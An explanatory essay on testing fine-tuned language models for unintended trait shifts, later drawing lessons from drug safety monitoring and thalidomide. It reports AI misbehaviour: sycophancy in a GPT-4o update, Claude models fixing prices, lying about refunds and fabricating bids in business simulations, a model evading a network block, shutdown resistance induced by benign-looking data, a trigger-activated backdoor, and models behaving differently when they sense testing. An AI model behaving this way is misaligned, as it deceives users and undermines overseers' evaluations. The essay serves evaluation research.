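# What drug safety monitoring and software regression testing teach about detecting unexpected trait shifts in fine-tuned AI models

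## What does a trait panel test, and what would it have to certify?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. What it writes depends on billions of numbers, its weights, which a developer sets by training the model on examples. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on far fewer examples and for a narrower purpose. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical questions. The general model is the base model, and the result is a fine-tune.

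The same weights produce every answer a model gives, so training that changes how it talks about medicine can also change how it talks about everything else. Developers worry about changes in the model's traits, which are lasting tendencies in how it behaves across many prompts, such as flattery, honesty or caution. Flattery counts as a trait if the model habitually flatters people about their poems, business plans and medical theories, but not if it does so in only one answer. An untargeted shift is a change in a trait that the fine-tuning was not meant to change.

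Such shifts are common. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models on one trait at a time, using only 50 example answers per trait, then scored them on all 24 traits in their set. Teaching cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, and teaching them to claim sentience strengthened their tendency towards self-preservation. Traits also shifted when the researchers fine-tuned on data designed to teach nothing in particular. In the small model Qwen3.5-9B, these shifts were about half as large as those typically seen in a trait when the training targeted a different one.

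### How a panel works

Developers usually look for untargeted shifts with a trait panel, a fixed list of traits, each with its own prompts and scoring rule. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes about the simplest way to score one trait. The model answers 20 open-ended questions ten times each, because models choose words partly at random and rarely give the same answer twice. A second model, the judge, then scores each of the 200 answers from 0 to 100 against a written description of the trait.

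To turn this into a before-and-after test, a developer puts the same questions to the base model and the fine-tune, keeps the settings and the judge the same, and subtracts:

shift in a trait = average score of the fine-tune − average score of the base model

If flattery averages 12 before fine-tuning and 31 after, the shift is 19 points. The panel's result is the list of these differences, one for each trait.

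More careful trait panels add safeguards. Hunter and colleagues wrote at least 100 test questions per trait and, before scoring, threw out any answer that their judge model classified as revealing nothing about the trait. A second judge model rescored 1,200 answers. The two models' scores correlated at 0.92 overall (1 would be perfect agreement) but at only 0.69 on the worst trait, and the researchers only spot-checked the scores against human opinion.

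Even with a perfect judge, the difference between the two scores would rarely be exactly zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, put the same questions to the same unchanged models twice. Scores for self-interest (whether a model seeks resources or independence that its task doesn't require) typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs. Kaplan's test used 30 questions in six wordings each, and the smallest shift it could reliably detect ranged from about 3 points to about 11, depending on the model and its settings. A report of "no change" from such a test means no change larger than the smallest shift it can reliably detect.

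The choice of baseline also matters. Kaplan mostly compared models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice with models fine-tuned on correct advice, which isolates the effect of the harmful content. A developer who wants to vouch for a fine-tune also needs to compare it with the base model, because users get everything that the fine-tuning changed. Even training on correct medical advice, which looks harmless, lowered Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 points when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

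### A very broad panel: the audit of Claude Opus 4.8

AI companies run much bigger versions of this before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report of test results that the company published with the model in May, describes an "automated behavioral audit" built on about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Some scenarios set up attempts at misuse, some give the model a chance to misbehave unprompted, some involve routine work with simulated users, and others try to bring out behaviour that is surprising rather than harmful.

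The descriptions are fixed, and so are the dimensions on which a judge model scores the results. The card's alignment chapter defines 42 dimensions, including fraud, sycophancy, and character traits such as warmth, humour and intellectual depth. Another is "character drift", the loss of good traits over a very long conversation.

A third model, the investigator, improvises the conversations from a scenario description. It can write the target's standing instructions, play the user, invent tools and fake their output, write replies on the target's behalf, or return to an earlier point and try another approach. In some sessions it gives the target real tools on an isolated computer. A single session can contain dozens of separate conversations. Anthropic had two investigator models each work through the whole list of scenarios, which gives about 2,600 sessions per model under test.

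Improvisation widens the range of prompts but doesn't add to the list of things the judge scores. One dimension, "misaligned behavior", is a catch-all, which helps with bad conduct that has no name yet, provided the judge recognises it as bad. The audit also compares one release with another, so it shows how Opus 4.8 differs from earlier Claude models, not what any particular round of training did. This matters because Anthropic traced some of the dishonesty in the previous model, Opus 4.7, to training in business skills. Anthropic has kept using the audit, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a section on the audit's potential blind spots.

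### Four ways to miss a shift

A trait panel can miss a shift if the trait isn't on its list, no prompt brings the trait out, the trait shows up too rarely to appear in the sample, or it does appear and someone discounts it.

The people who write a trait panel choose in advance from the traits they can already imagine, so the panel can miss a new kind of change. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of fixed benchmarks in general in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. For example, people who tried Opus 4.8 before release reported that it sometimes told them to go to bed, a harmless behavior that none of the panel's 42 definitions covers. Forecasting which traits will shift, and listing those, doesn't work well either. Hunter and colleagues asked a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to predict the shifts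 from the test materials, and its best forecasts correlated with the measured shifts at only about 0.35. Fine-tuning other models on the same data predicted them better, at 0.71, but that method only covers traits that somebody has already decided to measure.

A panel can test for a trait and still miss a shift in it. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its self-interest score was 1.2 points worse than that of the version trained on correct advice, a difference well within the noise. When Kaplan switched reasoning off and asked the same questions of the same weights, the gap was 30 points. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

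Models can also detect that they are being tested. Opus 4.8 easily told the audit's fully simulated sessions apart from real ones, though its behaviour changed only modestly when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of that awareness. The problem may be growing. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's report on the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about which way those choices went, or how far. The figure makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that the audit makes the model look better than it is, but doesn't prove it.

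A panel can easily miss a rare behaviour. If a fine-tuned model does something alarming in one answer out of a thousand, a panel that collects 200 answers has an 82% chance of missing it. Real cases can be rarer. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Opus 4.8, it found the model trying to get around a network block in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. A panel of 200 answers would have at most about a 2% chance of catching something that rare. The audit is far larger, but it runs only about two sessions per scenario description, so a behaviour that depends on one particular situation has few chances to appear.

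Finally, a judge model can miss harm that is present in the answers. Kaplan gave a judge model a set of medical answers already known to be harmful, and it labelled 77% of them harmful. Kaplan argues that errors like this largely cancel out, because a lenient judge is lenient both before and after fine-tuning. That is right for a constant bias, but a judge that misses about a quarter of harmful answers will also understate any rise in them by about a quarter. As Kaplan acknowledges, it will completely miss a change confined to the kinds of harm it doesn't recognise.

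People can also discount a shift, sometimes just by averaging scores. In a preliminary run over seven traits, Kaplan's fully harmful fine-tune scored 2.6 points worse overall, a difference too small to separate from noise, but its self-interest score had worsened by about 18 points. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have passed the model. In 2025, some testers said that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o felt off, and the company released it anyway.

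### Three things "certified" might mean

To certify a fine-tune is to state, on test evidence, that its untargeted traits have not shifted beyond a stated limit. People could take that statement in at least three ways:

- (a) Nothing has shifted.
- (b) No listed trait has shifted by more than a set amount on the test prompts.
- (c) Any serious new behaviour is rarer than a stated rate in real use.

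Nobody should certify that nothing has shifted, because no finite test could establish this, and the experiments with neutral data and correct medical advice suggest that it will usually be false.

A panel can support only the claim about listed traits. To make that claim, the developer has to choose a limit beforehand and then show that the whole margin of error around each measured shift falls inside it. Failing to detect a shift is not enough. For some of Kaplan's comparisons, the test detected no shift, but the margin was too wide to rule out a 5-point change, so a 5-point certificate would have had no basis. The three-quarters-harmful Qwen would have qualified for one with reasoning on, because its self-interest score was within 3 points of the correct-advice version's, margin of error included. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points lower than the correct-advice version.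 The certificate would have been accurate, but it would have badly misled an operator who ran the model without reasoning.

The claim about real use is closer to what a hospital or its patients want to know. It covers behaviour that nobody thought to list, and it concerns the deployment distribution, the mix of prompts and situations in real use, which may look nothing like a panel's questions. Supporting it would take a sample drawn from that mix, a way to recognise serious problems that nobody has named in advance, and enough cases to put a statistical upper limit on how often they occur. The claim is less strict than a panel in one respect, because it allows harmless changes. A model that became ten points warmer after fine-tuning would break a 5-point limit on listed traits without seriously harming anyone. A panel can therefore fail a model that is safe in use or pass one that is not,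 and showing that the listed traits held steady does not show that serious surprises are rare.

Drug regulators and software engineers have worked with this gap for decades. A blood pressure drug also reaches organs it isn't meant to treat, and trials can follow only a limited number of patients and look for a limited number of effects before the drug goes on sale. Regulators therefore collect reports of harm from doctors and patients after approval. A programmer who changes one function reruns old tests to check that the rest of the program still works, but those tests try a tiny share of the inputs that users will eventually supply. Software engineers therefore measure how much of a program their tests exercise and have machines generate new inputs. Neither comparison is exact. A developer can run the same fine-tune thousands of times from an identical starting point, which no drug trial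 can do with a patient, and there is rarely a specification for how much flattery counts as a bug.

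## Which trait shifts have slipped past testing, and what caught them?

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then its main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that the new version was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. On Monday it began restoring the old version. Most of what outsiders know about the failure comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that Friday.

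The model complimented users excessively and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many relied on it for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. For each update, the company typically tries many small training changes separately, combines them into one model, and tests that model before release. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own and were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

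In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a reward signal at this stage based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also saw cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

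Before the launch, OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered the harm a malicious user might do. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The users who had the new version seemed to like it.

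The A/B test was a poor check on this particular update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal had trained the model to win. A model that has learned to please people at the moment they click will do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement that week, that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

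The last check was a group of expert testers who talked to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its changed tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI relied on the good numbers from its evaluations and users over these testers' unease, which it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine, so it's hard to tell how much weight their unease deserved at the time.

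This case shows two of the four ways to miss a shift. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and when people noticed something anyway, the company discounted it. OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. It had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A good launch test for sycophancy would probably have caught the shift.

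OpenAI caught the shift by monitoring early usage and user feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and the full rollback then took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act that quickly because the shift was common and the model had many users. A hospital with a few hundred users and a rarer problem would have waited much longer for the same evidence.

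OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch checks and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The new tests cover only one trait. OpenAI's promise to block a launch on testers' judgement alone, even when the A/B results look good, is broader because testers can notice a trait nobody has written a test for. OpenAI conceded that its evaluations would still miss things, and that real use would sometimes reveal changes in tone or style first.

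### Claude Opus 4.7 and its business training

Anthropic tested its models for honesty at length. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the model's launch announcement in April 2026, reported low rates of deception and better honesty than Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged the model "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior" overall. News coverage was just as positive, including Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi summarized the system card's honesty findings as better than Opus 4.6 but well below Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had kept on limited release.

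Six weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.8 system card that part of Opus 4.7's training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". This training focused on business skills and on standing up to adversarial agents, which are other AI programs that try to cheat or manipulate the model. Anthropic left it out of Opus 4.8. The company doesn't describe the training data, but one plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for bargaining hard learns to bluff, then starts to deceive in other situations too.

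Outsiders can see this kind of behaviour most clearly in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation from the testing company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, manages stock and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all behaved deceptively in the company's business simulations. They formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other behaviours. Since Opus 4.6 behaved this way too, the training that Anthropic removed can't fully explain the behaviour unless Opus 4.6 had similar training.

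The removal also reduced performance. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 finished the year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic attributes the lower balance to these weaknesses and says it is working on training that improves business skills without the dishonesty.

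I would be wrong, though, to read the whole gap of nearly $8,000 as the price of honesty.

On the "High" effort setting, the gap shrank to about $2,200 ($5,787 for Opus 4.8 and $7,971 for Opus 4.7). Andon Labs suspects that at maximum effort Opus 4.8 wrote so much reasoning, about five times as much as Opus 4.7, that it kept filling its working memory and had to compress the contents. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and charged too much for Coke, problems with no obvious link to scammers or haggling. The smaller gap is probably the better estimate of what the removal cost, though still a rough one.

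There may also have been a downside outside the simulation. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat easier than Opus 4.7 to hijack with prompt injections (instructions hidden in material such as a web page or a file), though its safeguards closed the gap in practice. A LessWrong review, *Claude Opus 4.8*, gives the missing training as the likely cause, which would mean that fixing one untargeted shift produced another.

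Anthropic has not disclosed how or when it found the problem, how much dishonesty the training added, or how it separated the effect of this training from everything else that went into the model. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) write in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that the effect came to light after deployment. They cite the Opus 4.8 card, but Anthropic's explanation there gives no date. The explanation appears in a passage about Andon Labs' tests, so those tests may have prompted the discovery. Anthropic also notes that other recent system cards had discussed worrying behaviour in the simulation, so some of the misconduct was already known. The new finding was the link to a particular kind of training.

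This makes the case hard to classify. Anthropic's list included honesty, so the problem wasn't a missing trait. Most likely, most of the test prompts didn't bring out the dishonesty, since few honesty tests resemble a year of competing for money against suppliers who cheat. The model's awareness of being tested may also have hidden some of it. thezvi reports that when Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to the model's sense of being monitored, Opus 4.7 in rare cases fabricated data, claimed to be human or planted a fake vulnerability in a codebase. Anthropic judged the overall effect modest. Nobody has shown publicly that the business training caused the dishonesty.

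It's also possible that the honesty tests worked fine. Suppose the business training lowered an honesty score by 3 points while the rest of the training raised it by 8. A comparison of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 would correctly show a 5-point improvement. To see the 3-point loss, Anthropic would have to train a second version without the business data and compare the two, which is expensive for a large model.

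The behaviour came back in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 inventing a rival quote to push a supplier's price down. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In July Anthropic reported that the next model, Claude Opus 5, showed "no new concerning alignment properties". Days later, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had set a Vending-Bench record of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. Both reports can be true, because fabricating bids was not a new behaviour. The simulations don't show how these models would run a real shop, since Fable 5 often recognised that it was in a simulation and sometimes reasoned that its customers weren't real.

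### Emergent misalignment, the laboratory case

Neither company has published a controlled experiment that isolates the cause of its problem. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran one on a different shift, reported in *Emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. Then they asked the fine-tuned model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

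On eight selected questions, the fine-tune gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For instance, the fine-tune said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On a larger set of questions that the team had chosen in advance, its rate was about 6%, so the measured rate depends heavily on the choice of questions.

The comparison groups help narrow down the cause of the misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, so training on code wasn't the cause. The insecure code alone wasn't the cause either, because the misalignment almost disappeared when the team kept the same insecure answers but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

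A developer who fine-tunes a model for programming might well test only its programming and miss this shift. A general panel would find it easily, since a 20% rate means about 40 bad answers in 200. But the team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. This model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A panel would almost certainly miss this shift, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know to include it in the prompts.

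The researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Their data would at least have alerted a careful reader, because it showed an assistant providing insecure code without a warning, which is plainly wrong.

### Ordinary-looking data with surprising effects

Ye and colleagues, at the AI research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, built a system to automatically find data that looks harmless but has the same effect. Before their study, researchers had only dozens of examples, which they had built by hand or found by chance.

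The team picked eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and talking as though it were the nineteenth century. For each, they looked for datasets that read like ordinary training material but made the behaviour more common after fine-tuning, an effect that someone reading the data would not predict.

One of their search methods imitates evolution:

1. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, some of them on everyday topics such as financial advice.
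2. A model turns each description into about 150 questions and answers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each dataset and measure how often it shows the behaviour. Judge models score how natural the data looks and how hard its effect is to predict.
4. The best descriptions survive, a model makes small edits to them, and the cycle repeats.

A second method trained a model to rewrite the answers in real training data so they would push Qwen towards the behaviour. Two other methods started from existing datasets and used a "teacher" model instructed to have the trait, either to write new answers or to pick the examples that best fitted the trait.

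Because a search like this can fool its own judge models, Ye and colleagues rescored the results with stronger judges that the search had never used. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 still raised the target behaviour above its usual rate. One of them contains only questions and answers about everyday matters, none concerning distress, yet the model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The judge rated this dataset as natural as real training data, and far more natural than the insecure code from the emergent misalignment experiment.

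The effects extended beyond one small model. The team fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. Among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, 53% did.

### Can people predict a shift by reading the data?

Ye and colleagues then tested whether experts could predict the effects. They chose 64 datasets, eight for each behaviour, and recruited 25 machine learning researchers, four of whom failed an attention check. The other 21 each read eight datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, on the same datasets.

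Random guessing among the eight options would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets produced several behaviours and the team counted a guess as correct if it named any of them. When only the behaviour targeted by the search counted, the researchers scored 21%, the model 57% and random guessing 12.5%.

The model's lead is also less impressive than it looks. When it missed the target behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to produce. Someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 67% and beaten the human experts.

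This casts doubt on choosing a panel's traits by reading the training data and asking what it might change. The experts in the study did only slightly better than chance at picking the right behaviour from a list of eight that always included it, and a developer would have no such list. They did worst on the most natural-looking datasets, which most resemble what a developer would use. However, they typically spent under three minutes on each dataset, and a developer could spend days.

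If a random pick from eight behaviours is right half the time, the average dataset in the study produced about four of them. A developer who correctly predicted one and tested only for that would miss the other three. Running all eight tests would have found them without any prediction. Reading the data, or having a strong model read it, can therefore help developers choose traits to add to a panel, but it doesn't justify leaving any out.

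The study doesn't show how often ordinary training data has effects like these, because the search kept the datasets that had them. The effects were often small, some vanished when the team repeated the fine-tuning, and the datasets were tiny by industry standards. Small effects are easy to miss in a small sample, so a panel could test for the right trait and still miss the shift. All 6,575 datasets produce behaviours that the researchers had named before they started. They found the extra effects by running the tests for the other seven behaviours, so they would have missed any change that none of the eight tests covered.

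## How do drug regulators find side effects that nobody listed?

A drug company must test a new medicine on people before selling it, and regulators use the results to decide whether to approve it. These trials give the best evidence available at that point, but they share some of the limits of a trait panel.

### What trials miss

Drug trials are too small to reliably reveal rare side effects. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it during the trials. The chance that at least one of them gets liver failure from it is about 26%, and a single case could easily be mistaken for a coincidence.

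Common illnesses can be even harder to link to a drug. If 1% of patients normally have a heart attack during a trial and the drug raises that to 1.2%, then with 3,000 people in each group, there would be about 30 heart attacks without the drug and 36 with it. Chance alone often produces a gap that size. But if a million people take the drug, the same difference means 2,000 extra heart attacks.

Trials are also short. In the late 1950s, doctors began prescribing a new sedative, thalidomide. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the doctor Leslie Florence wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken it for eight months to two years. They had tingling in the feet and then the hands, cold extremities and night cramps. A three-month trial would probably have ended before these symptoms began.

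The people who take a drug after approval also differ from those in its trials. Companies usually exclude pregnant women, and often exclude frail people and those taking several other medicines. In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) found that 42% of the reports that give an age in Japan's database of suspected side effects concern people aged 75 or over, and 28% of reports list six or more drugs. Few trials recruit many such patients. Doctors also know little about a drug's rare or slow effects when it is approved, as *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* points out, and those effects are often serious.

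Trial planners choose the main measurements in advance, such as tumour size and a set of blood tests. Staff also write down other problems that patients mention, which makes a trial more open to unexpected findings than a trait panel. But this works only if the patient mentions the problem and somebody thinks it is worth recording.

Some side effects are so unexpected that nobody would plan a trial to look for them. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) lists the suspected effects that the EU's drug safety committee assessed that year. One lung cancer drug made eyelashes grow. A prostate cancer drug caused falsely high readings on a blood test for digoxin, a heart medicine, which could have led a doctor to cut a dose that the patient needed. The committee recommended new wording in the product information for both drugs.

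### Thalidomide

A West German company developed thalidomide in 1954, and doctors prescribed it for anxiety, insomnia and nausea in pregnancy. A few animal studies had suggested it was safer than the barbiturates of the time, and 46 other countries licensed it, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. Then doctors began to see babies with badly shortened arms and legs.

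Where these babies were born was a strong clue. According to an account from Sydney University Press, West Germany had thousands of them and East Germany had none. Canada had more than 150 and the United States almost none. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), strongly doubted its safety, and it never reached the American market.

On 18 November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, told a conference in Düsseldorf that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide early in pregnancy. Four weeks later *The Lancet* printed *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, a letter from an Australian obstetrician (McBride, 1961). McBride wrote that about 1.5% of babies normally have some congenital abnormality, but that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had multiple severe ones.

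Lenz started from the affected babies and looked back at what their mothers took. His figure isn't conclusive without a comparison, because a drug that nearly every pregnant woman took would appear in nearly every history even if it were harmless. McBride started from the women who took the drug and compared their babies with the usual rate. If anything, his comparison understated the increase, because the usual rate of 1.5% covered every kind of abnormality, while the 20% covered only severe multiple ones.

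According to *The clinical case report*, the drug company announced on 2 December that it would take thalidomide off the market. McBride's letter, which people often credit with stopping the drug, appeared two weeks later. By the time several countries had withdrawn thalidomide, about 10,000 affected children had been born. The first documented case dated from 1956, so doctors took about five years to publicly connect such cases to the drug.

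Thalidomide's harm might have gone unnoticed for much longer if it had been less striking. The limb defects it caused are normally so rare that a few cases in one clinic stand out. If the drug had caused a modest rise in heart attacks, no single doctor could have noticed, because every doctor sees heart attacks anyway. Finding that kind of harm requires reports from many doctors and some way of comparing them.

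In 1963 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), asked member countries to systematically collect information on serious drug reactions, especially after a drug's release. Ten countries began pooling their reports through a WHO programme in 1968. By November 2023 the programme had 178 members, 22 of them associates, according to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Ministry of Health.

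### What happens to one report

The basic unit of this system is the spontaneous report, an unsolicited report from a doctor, patient or company that a drug may have caused harm. Suppose a man is taking dabrafenib and trametinib, a pair of drugs for skin cancer, and the skin inside an old tattoo turns red and raised. Nobody has asked him about his tattoos, but he mentions it to his doctor, who sends a short report to the country's monitoring centre.

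The patient could also have reported it himself, or either of them could have told the company. Companies sent 86% of the reports that the European Medicines Agency received in 2025 about drugs already on sale. A company has 15 days to pass on a serious case and 90 days for any other.

Besides the description, a report can include the patient's age and sex, when the problem began and ended, its outcome, and what each drug was for. According to *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients*, the reporter also classifies each drug as "suspected", "interacting" (suspected of causing harm together with another drug) or "concomitant" (taken at the same time but not suspected).

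The doctor can describe the tattoo in any words at all. Somebody then has to translate the description into a standard term, because a computer can't easily count "angry red tattoo", "raised ink" and "itching where he had the anchor done" as the same thing. The standard vocabulary is MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. It has five levels, as *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* sets out:

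1. Lowest level terms are closest to the words that reporters use.
2. Preferred terms each stand for a single medical concept. Most statistics use this level.
3. High level terms group related preferred terms.
4. High level group terms collect those groups into broader ones.
5. System organ classes are the broadest categories, such as "skin and subcutaneous tissue disorders", where the tattoo reaction belongs.

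MedDRA is also a finite list, but Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 24,537 different preferred terms in the reports of four large databases. The audit of Claude Opus 4.8 had 42 dimensions. More importantly, in drug monitoring the patient describes the problem first and a coder then looks for a suitable term, whereas a trait panel starts from its list. If no term fits well, the coder has to use the nearest one, but the report still exists. Reports can also include free text, so a reviewer who suspects that a term leaves something out can often read what happened.

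Coding loses information, and two coders may file similar cases under different terms, which splits a cluster into pieces too small to notice. MedDRA therefore includes ready-made groups of terms for important topics, so an analyst can search a whole group at once.

Coding habits also change. In US reports from the Americas, the share concerning medication errors and similar problems rose from 1.4% before 2015 to 5.1% since then. Panajotovikj and Mestres suspect that people now recognise and code such errors more often, rather than make more of them.

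From the national centre the report goes on to VigiBase, the global database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden keeps for WHO. Contributing reports is a condition of belonging to the WHO programme, as the centre explains in *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. The main databases had reached these sizes by the end of 2025:

| Database | Where the reports come from | Reports |
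|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | More than 160 countries | 42.4 million |
| EudraVigilance | Europe and elsewhere, on drugs authorised or under trial in Europe | 31.3 million, on 17.9 million cases |
| FAERS | Mostly the Americas | 26.3 million |
| JADER | Japan | 0.9 million |

On 11 March 2026, the FDA moved the data from the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) into a new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), according to its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks Identified*. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* reported that AEMS also replaces the separate American system for vaccines.

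Adding the totals would count many reports twice. Panajotovikj and Mestres found about 11.1 million reports that appear in both VigiBase and FAERS. Duplicates also occur within a single database, for example when a doctor and a company both report the same patient. The European Medicines Agency checked more than 200,000 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025. Finding duplicates matters because twelve reports of a rare reaction are much less alarming if they describe only five patients.

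### Comparing one drug with all the others

Reports about one drug don't show on their own whether an event is unusually common. Twelve reports of hearing loss might be a lot or very few, depending on how many people take the drug and how often they would lose their hearing without it, and the database contains neither number. Analysts therefore use the reports about all other drugs as a comparison group. They look for disproportionality, which means that an event makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports.

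The calculation starts from a table of two rows and two columns. Mukhopadhyay and Markatou (2025), in *SurVigilance*, a paper on a tool for downloading safety data, give the general version. Here is an invented example with 100,000 reports:

| | Hearing loss | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 600 | d = 99,000 | 99,600 |
| Total | 612 | 99,388 | 100,000 |

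The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of all the other reports:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = (12 ÷ 400) ÷ (600 ÷ 99,600) ≈ 5.0

Hearing loss makes up 3% of the reports on drug X and 0.6% of the reports on other drugs, so its share is about five times as large for drug X. If the drug had nothing to do with hearing loss and nothing else distorted the reports, the ratio of the two shares would be close to 1.

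The reporting odds ratio, or ROR, uses odds instead of shares. It compares reports that mention the event with reports that don't:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (12 ÷ 388) ÷ (600 ÷ 99,000) ≈ 5.1

The two ratios nearly agree here because hearing loss is a small part of the reports in both rows. They differ much more when one event accounts for a large share of a drug's reports. If 200 of the 400 reports on drug X mentioned hearing loss, the PRR would be about 83 and the ROR about 165.

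Another approach is to work out how many reports to expect if drug and event were unrelated. Hearing loss appears in 612 of the 100,000 reports, or 0.612%, so about that share of drug X's 400 reports should mention it:

expected count = (a + b) × (a + c) ÷ total = 400 × 612 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 2.4

The database has 12, where chance would give two or three. The information component, or IC, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses, puts this comparison on a scale of doublings:

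IC = log₂ [(a + 0.5) ÷ (expected count + 0.5)] = log₂ (12.5 ÷ 2.95) ≈ 2.1

An IC of 0 means the reports are about as frequent as expected, 1 means twice as frequent, and 2 means four times as frequent. The extra halves in the formula make tiny counts less likely to mislead.

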